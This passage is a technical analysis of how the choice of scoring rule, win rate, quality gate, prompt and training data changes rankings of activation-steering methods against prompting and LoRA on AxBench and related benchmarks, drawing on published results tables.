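| Rule | Unsteered fluency | A-PSR | LoReFT | Prompting | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean | 1.9 | 0.765 | 0.758 | 0.737 | 0.746 |
| Harmonic mean | 1.1 | 0.629 | 0.630 | 0.618 | 0.623 |
| Product | 1.9 | 0.458 | 0.450 | 0.446 | 0.440 |
| Product | 1.1 | 0.258 | 0.257 | 0.257 | 0.252 |
| Minimum | 1.9 | 0.706 | 0.654 | 0.529 | 0.589 |
| Minimum | 1.1 | 0.516 | 0.531 | 0.529 | 0.536 |

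With a lenient fluency judge, A-PSR wins under all three rules. Its lead is wide under the minimum because prompting's concept score is much lower than its other two scores. With a strict judge, fluency becomes A-PSR's weakest score, so the minimum ranks A-PSR last and LoRA first, even though the outputs are the same. Under the product, the top three methods are within 0.002 of one another. If the unsteered concept score were 0.2 instead of 0.1, prompting would lead under the product too.

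The harmonic mean of the averages puts LoRA above prompting with either fluency judge, but Yang and colleagues' own harmonic means, computed response by response, put prompting above LoRA. LoRA may lose relevance in fewer outputs but more severely, so that more of its responses score zero. Because the approximation can reverse a ranking, differences of 0.01 in this table mean little. The only large difference is the gap under the minimum with a lenient judge. The approximation also keeps A-PSR at the strength that scored best on the harmonic mean, while the other three methods had no strength to choose. Joint success rates can't be calculated from the averages, because they depend on how often the same response passes every criterion.

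### Win rates on AxBench

A ranking can also change when the combining rule stays the same but the summary over concepts changes. Besides mean scores, Stanford NLP report a win rate, which is the share of concepts on which a method's harmonic mean beats that of sparse autoencoders, with ties counting as half a win. These are the results for layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B:

| Method | Mean score | Win rate |
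|---|---|---|
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 88.9% |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 90.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.637 | 90.0% |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 85.0% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 85.2% |
| DiffMean | 0.297 | 63.2% |
| Sparse autoencoders | 0.177 | 50.0% |

LoReFT has a higher mean score than prompting but a lower win rate. The order of LoRA and ReFT-r1 also differs between the two measures. A win counts the same whether the margin is 0.1 or 1.5, so a method that beats sparse autoencoders narrowly on many concepts can have a higher win rate than one that beats them by a lot on slightly fewer. Full fine-tuning matches prompting's win rate with a clearly lower mean, but Stanford NLP tested it on just 20 concepts, so a 90% win rate means 18 wins.

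Neither measure separates LoReFT from prompting at this layer. With 500 concepts and five evaluation instructions each, raising the scores of about five of the 2,500 outputs from 0 to 1.5 would account for the 0.003 lead in the mean. The gap in win rates is equivalent to five or six concepts.

Averaged over the available settings, the mean score and the win rate rank all twelve methods in the same order, from prompting (94.5% win rate) to SSV (34.3%). But the win rate makes the strong methods look closer together. At layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, prompting's mean score is 2.7 times that of ReFT-r1 (1.072 to 0.401), while their win rates are 99.1% and 76.0%. The win rate also doesn't show how often prompting beats ReFT-r1 directly, because it compares each method only with sparse autoencoders.

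### One steering method on four benchmarks

Xenos and colleagues come closest to comparing prompting and steering under several rules, because they use three rules across four benchmarks, plus a joint success rate for long conversations. Their steering method, Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), looks for directions along which examples of the target concept vary a lot and examples of other concepts vary little. It keeps only the part of the steering vector along those directions and adds it at one layer.

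The table shows their results for Gemma-2-9B and includes CAA, the plain difference of averages, for comparison. Each personality or emotion score is the highest trait score a method reached at any strength that kept fluency and relevance above 85 out of 100.

| Benchmark | Rule | Unsteered | Prompting | CAA | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench (0–2) | Harmonic mean | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
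| TruthfulQA (0–100) | Product | 79.5 | 71.9 | 84.8 | 92.2 |
| Five personality traits (0–100) | Quality gate | 60.7 | 70.4 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
| Seven emotions (0–100) | Quality gate | 23.2 | 76.7 | 78.9 | 89.4 |

Prompting wins on AxBench, and CCS wins on every other benchmark. The same is true on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, though on Qwen CCS beats prompting on personality by only half a point. On Gemma, even CAA beats prompting on the last three benchmarks, although it scores less than half as high as prompting on AxBench.

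The task changes along with the rule, as it does in the TruthfulQA results alone, so this isn't evidence that the harmonic mean puts steering at a disadvantage. In AxBench, the concept to insert often has nothing to do with the instruction, such as fishing in an answer about something else. Personality and emotion fit more easily into a reply. For example, one prompt is about how the model deals with frustration in a team project, and an extraverted reply can still answer it. TruthfulQA has no concept to insert. A fair test of the rule would require scoring the same AxBench outputs in all the ways above, which Xenos and colleagues don't do for prompting.

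Only CCS was tuned, which further complicates the comparison. Prompting used a single short sentence that asked the model to incorporate the concept, with nothing to adjust. For CCS, the researchers chose two settings for each concept by cross-validation, then picked the strength with the best score without cross-validating it. With ten instructions per AxBench concept, picking the best strength can raise the score noticeably by luck. Luck should matter less for personality and emotion, which had at least 55 prompts per target. This bias therefore can't easily explain the pattern, since it should help steering most on AxBench, where steering lost.

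### Raising the quality gate

The personality and emotion results depend on the choice of 85 as the gate. Xenos and colleagues repeated the selection at gates from 50 to 90 and expressed each score as a percentage increase over the unsteered model, averaged across the three models. They left out prompting, but its increase, calculated from the published scores in the main results, is 18% for personality and 272% for emotion.

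| Gate | CCS, personality | Linear-AcT, personality | CCS, emotion | PCA, emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +37% | +26% | +349% | +321% |
| 75 | +33% | +24% | +340% | +292% |
| 85 | +29% | +24% | +321% | +249% |
| 90 | +17% | +25% | +276% | +201% |

PCA here steers along the main directions in which the target examples vary. On emotion, CCS leads the other steering methods at every gate, and its lead over PCA grows as the gate rises. On personality, CCS leads at gates up to 85 but falls behind Linear-AcT at 90. That comparison isn't like for like, because Linear-AcT had no strength that passed the gate for one trait on Gemma, so its average includes only the other four traits on that model.

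If prompted text were good enough to pass a gate of 90 unchanged, prompting would be about level with CCS on both benchmarks, with 18% against 17% on one and 272% against 276% on the other. This is possible because Yang and colleagues found that prompting loses little fluency or relevance, though their tasks were different. Much of steering's advantage over prompting on these two benchmarks may therefore come from where the researchers set the gate.

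Xenos and colleagues also add a gate to the AxBench score. The score is still the harmonic mean, but a steering strength counts only if its fluency and relevance ratings both reach a set level. A method can have no strength that passes the gate for some concepts, so each column covers only the concepts for which every method has a passing strength on every model. The figures are again percentage increases over the unsteered model.

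| Method | No gate | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 404 | 368 | 303 | 193 | 184 | 91 |
| Linear-AcT | 198 | 182 | 162 | 128 | 138 | 74 |
| PCA | 193 | 180 | 138 | 96 | 119 | 87 |
| CAA | 143 | 129 | 101 | 67 | 67 | 48 |
| RepE | 119 | 109 | 90 | 70 | 69 | 44 |
| Concepts left | 50 | 50 | 50 | 45 | 32 | 11 |

CCS stays in first place, but its lead over the runner-up shrinks from 206 points to 4. The paper's figures show the order changing below first place, although its text describes the order as the same at every gate. RepE, which steers along the strongest direction separating target examples from the rest, overtakes CAA at gates of 1.4 and 1.5, and PCA overtakes Linear-AcT at 1.6. Only 11 of the 50 concepts remain at 1.6, all of them concepts on which every method could write clean text, so some of the narrowing probably comes from losing the harder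 concepts. PCA's figure rises between 1.4 and 1.5 for the same reason, as the researchers point out, since a stricter gate can't improve steering.

Prompting is missing from this test too. Without a gate, its AxBench scores amount to an increase of about 520%, compared with 404% for CCS. The gate lowers scores most for methods that change the text a lot, so prompting would probably still win on AxBench with the gate, and by a wider margin.

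### Twenty turns of conversation

In the last comparison, Xenos and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B through 30 conversations of 20 turns each, covering five AxBench concepts. A reply passes if it scores at least 1 on both concept and fluency. The table gives the percentage of replies that pass, averaged separately over the first three turns and the last three.

| Method | Concept | Fluency | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
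| CCS | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |
| Prompting | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |
| Linear-AcT | 66 → 59 | 83 → 76 | 52 → 37 |
| CAA | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |

Of the two leading methods, the prompted model gradually stops expressing the concept but stays fluent, while the steered model keeps expressing the concept but becomes less fluent. CCS ends up ahead by 80% to 71%, and most other rules give the same winner. On the last turns, CCS wins under the plain average, the harmonic mean, the product and the minimum of the concept and fluency rates. Prompting would win under a gate that required 90% of replies to be fluent.

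The lack of relevance ratings after the first turn is a bigger worry than how the score combines the other ratings. The researchers stopped rating relevance because the later questions depend on the earlier conversation, but strong steering tends to make replies less relevant. If just over one in nine of the successful CCS replies near the end ignored the question, and none of the prompted ones did, prompting would be ahead. With 30 conversations per method, a difference of 9 points could also be chance. Reminding the model of the concept halfway through might well have restored prompting's score with very little extra effort.

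### Larger changes under the same rule

Changes unrelated to the combining rule, such as a different prompt, can move scores more than the rule does. On Gemma-2-2B, Yang and colleagues' tailored prompts raised the harmonic mean by 0.844, while their fixed sentence raised it by 0.601. That difference is larger than the spread among the top four methods. With the fixed sentence as the baseline, five of the other methods in the table would score higher than prompting, instead of two.

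Training data also affects the scores. In a small experiment on ten AxBench concepts, Xenos and colleagues drew about 90% of the training examples from a single group of topics. The harmonic mean of a steering vector without their filtering step fell from 0.565 to 0.306, because the vector encoded the topic along with the concept. CCS scored 0.543 when trained on the same skewed examples.

The clearest case is the recovery of sparse autoencoders, which scored 0.191 and 0.140 on Gemma-2-9B in the original AxBench results. *Steering LLMs?* keeps the harmonic mean but changes how researchers find and label the features, in four steps:

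1. Take posts from Stack Exchange forums, where authors tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball".
2. For each feature, measure the share of words or word pieces in a post that activate it, and use that share to predict the post's tags.
3. Score the predictions by F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision (how many of the predicted posts have the tag) and recall (how many of the tagged posts the feature finds), with a correction for how common the tag is.
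4. Discard tags with too few posts and features with little direct influence on the model's output, then keep the 50 best matches.

On several forums, the selected features scored close to AxBench's LoRA results of about 0.6, roughly three times the old figure or more. The comparison with LoRA is loose because the LoRA scores come from other concepts and layers. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, which suggests that topics like baseball are easier to express than AxBench's often obscure ones. Easier labels can't be the whole explanation, though, because the selected features steered better than random ones even when both kept their original labels. A rerun with 100 random features and their old labels gave scores largely in line with AxBench's, so the new test procedure didn't cause the improvement.

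Prompting still has the higher combined score, but the gap between the two methods on the concept score has mostly closed, so much of the remaining difference comes from fluency and relevance. The rule therefore starts to matter again. A reader who mainly wants to know whether a feature represents a concept could call the result a draw, while someone who needs readable answers would choose prompting.

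The judge may still underrate these features. When the researchers steered towards "cavalry", the model explained an ambiguous sentence about a chicken by adding one about a hungry horse. The judge gave the answer 1 for fluency, 1 for relevance and 0 for concept, so the combined score was 0. If the judge had counted the horse as a weak reference to cavalry, the harmonic mean would have been 1, half the maximum.
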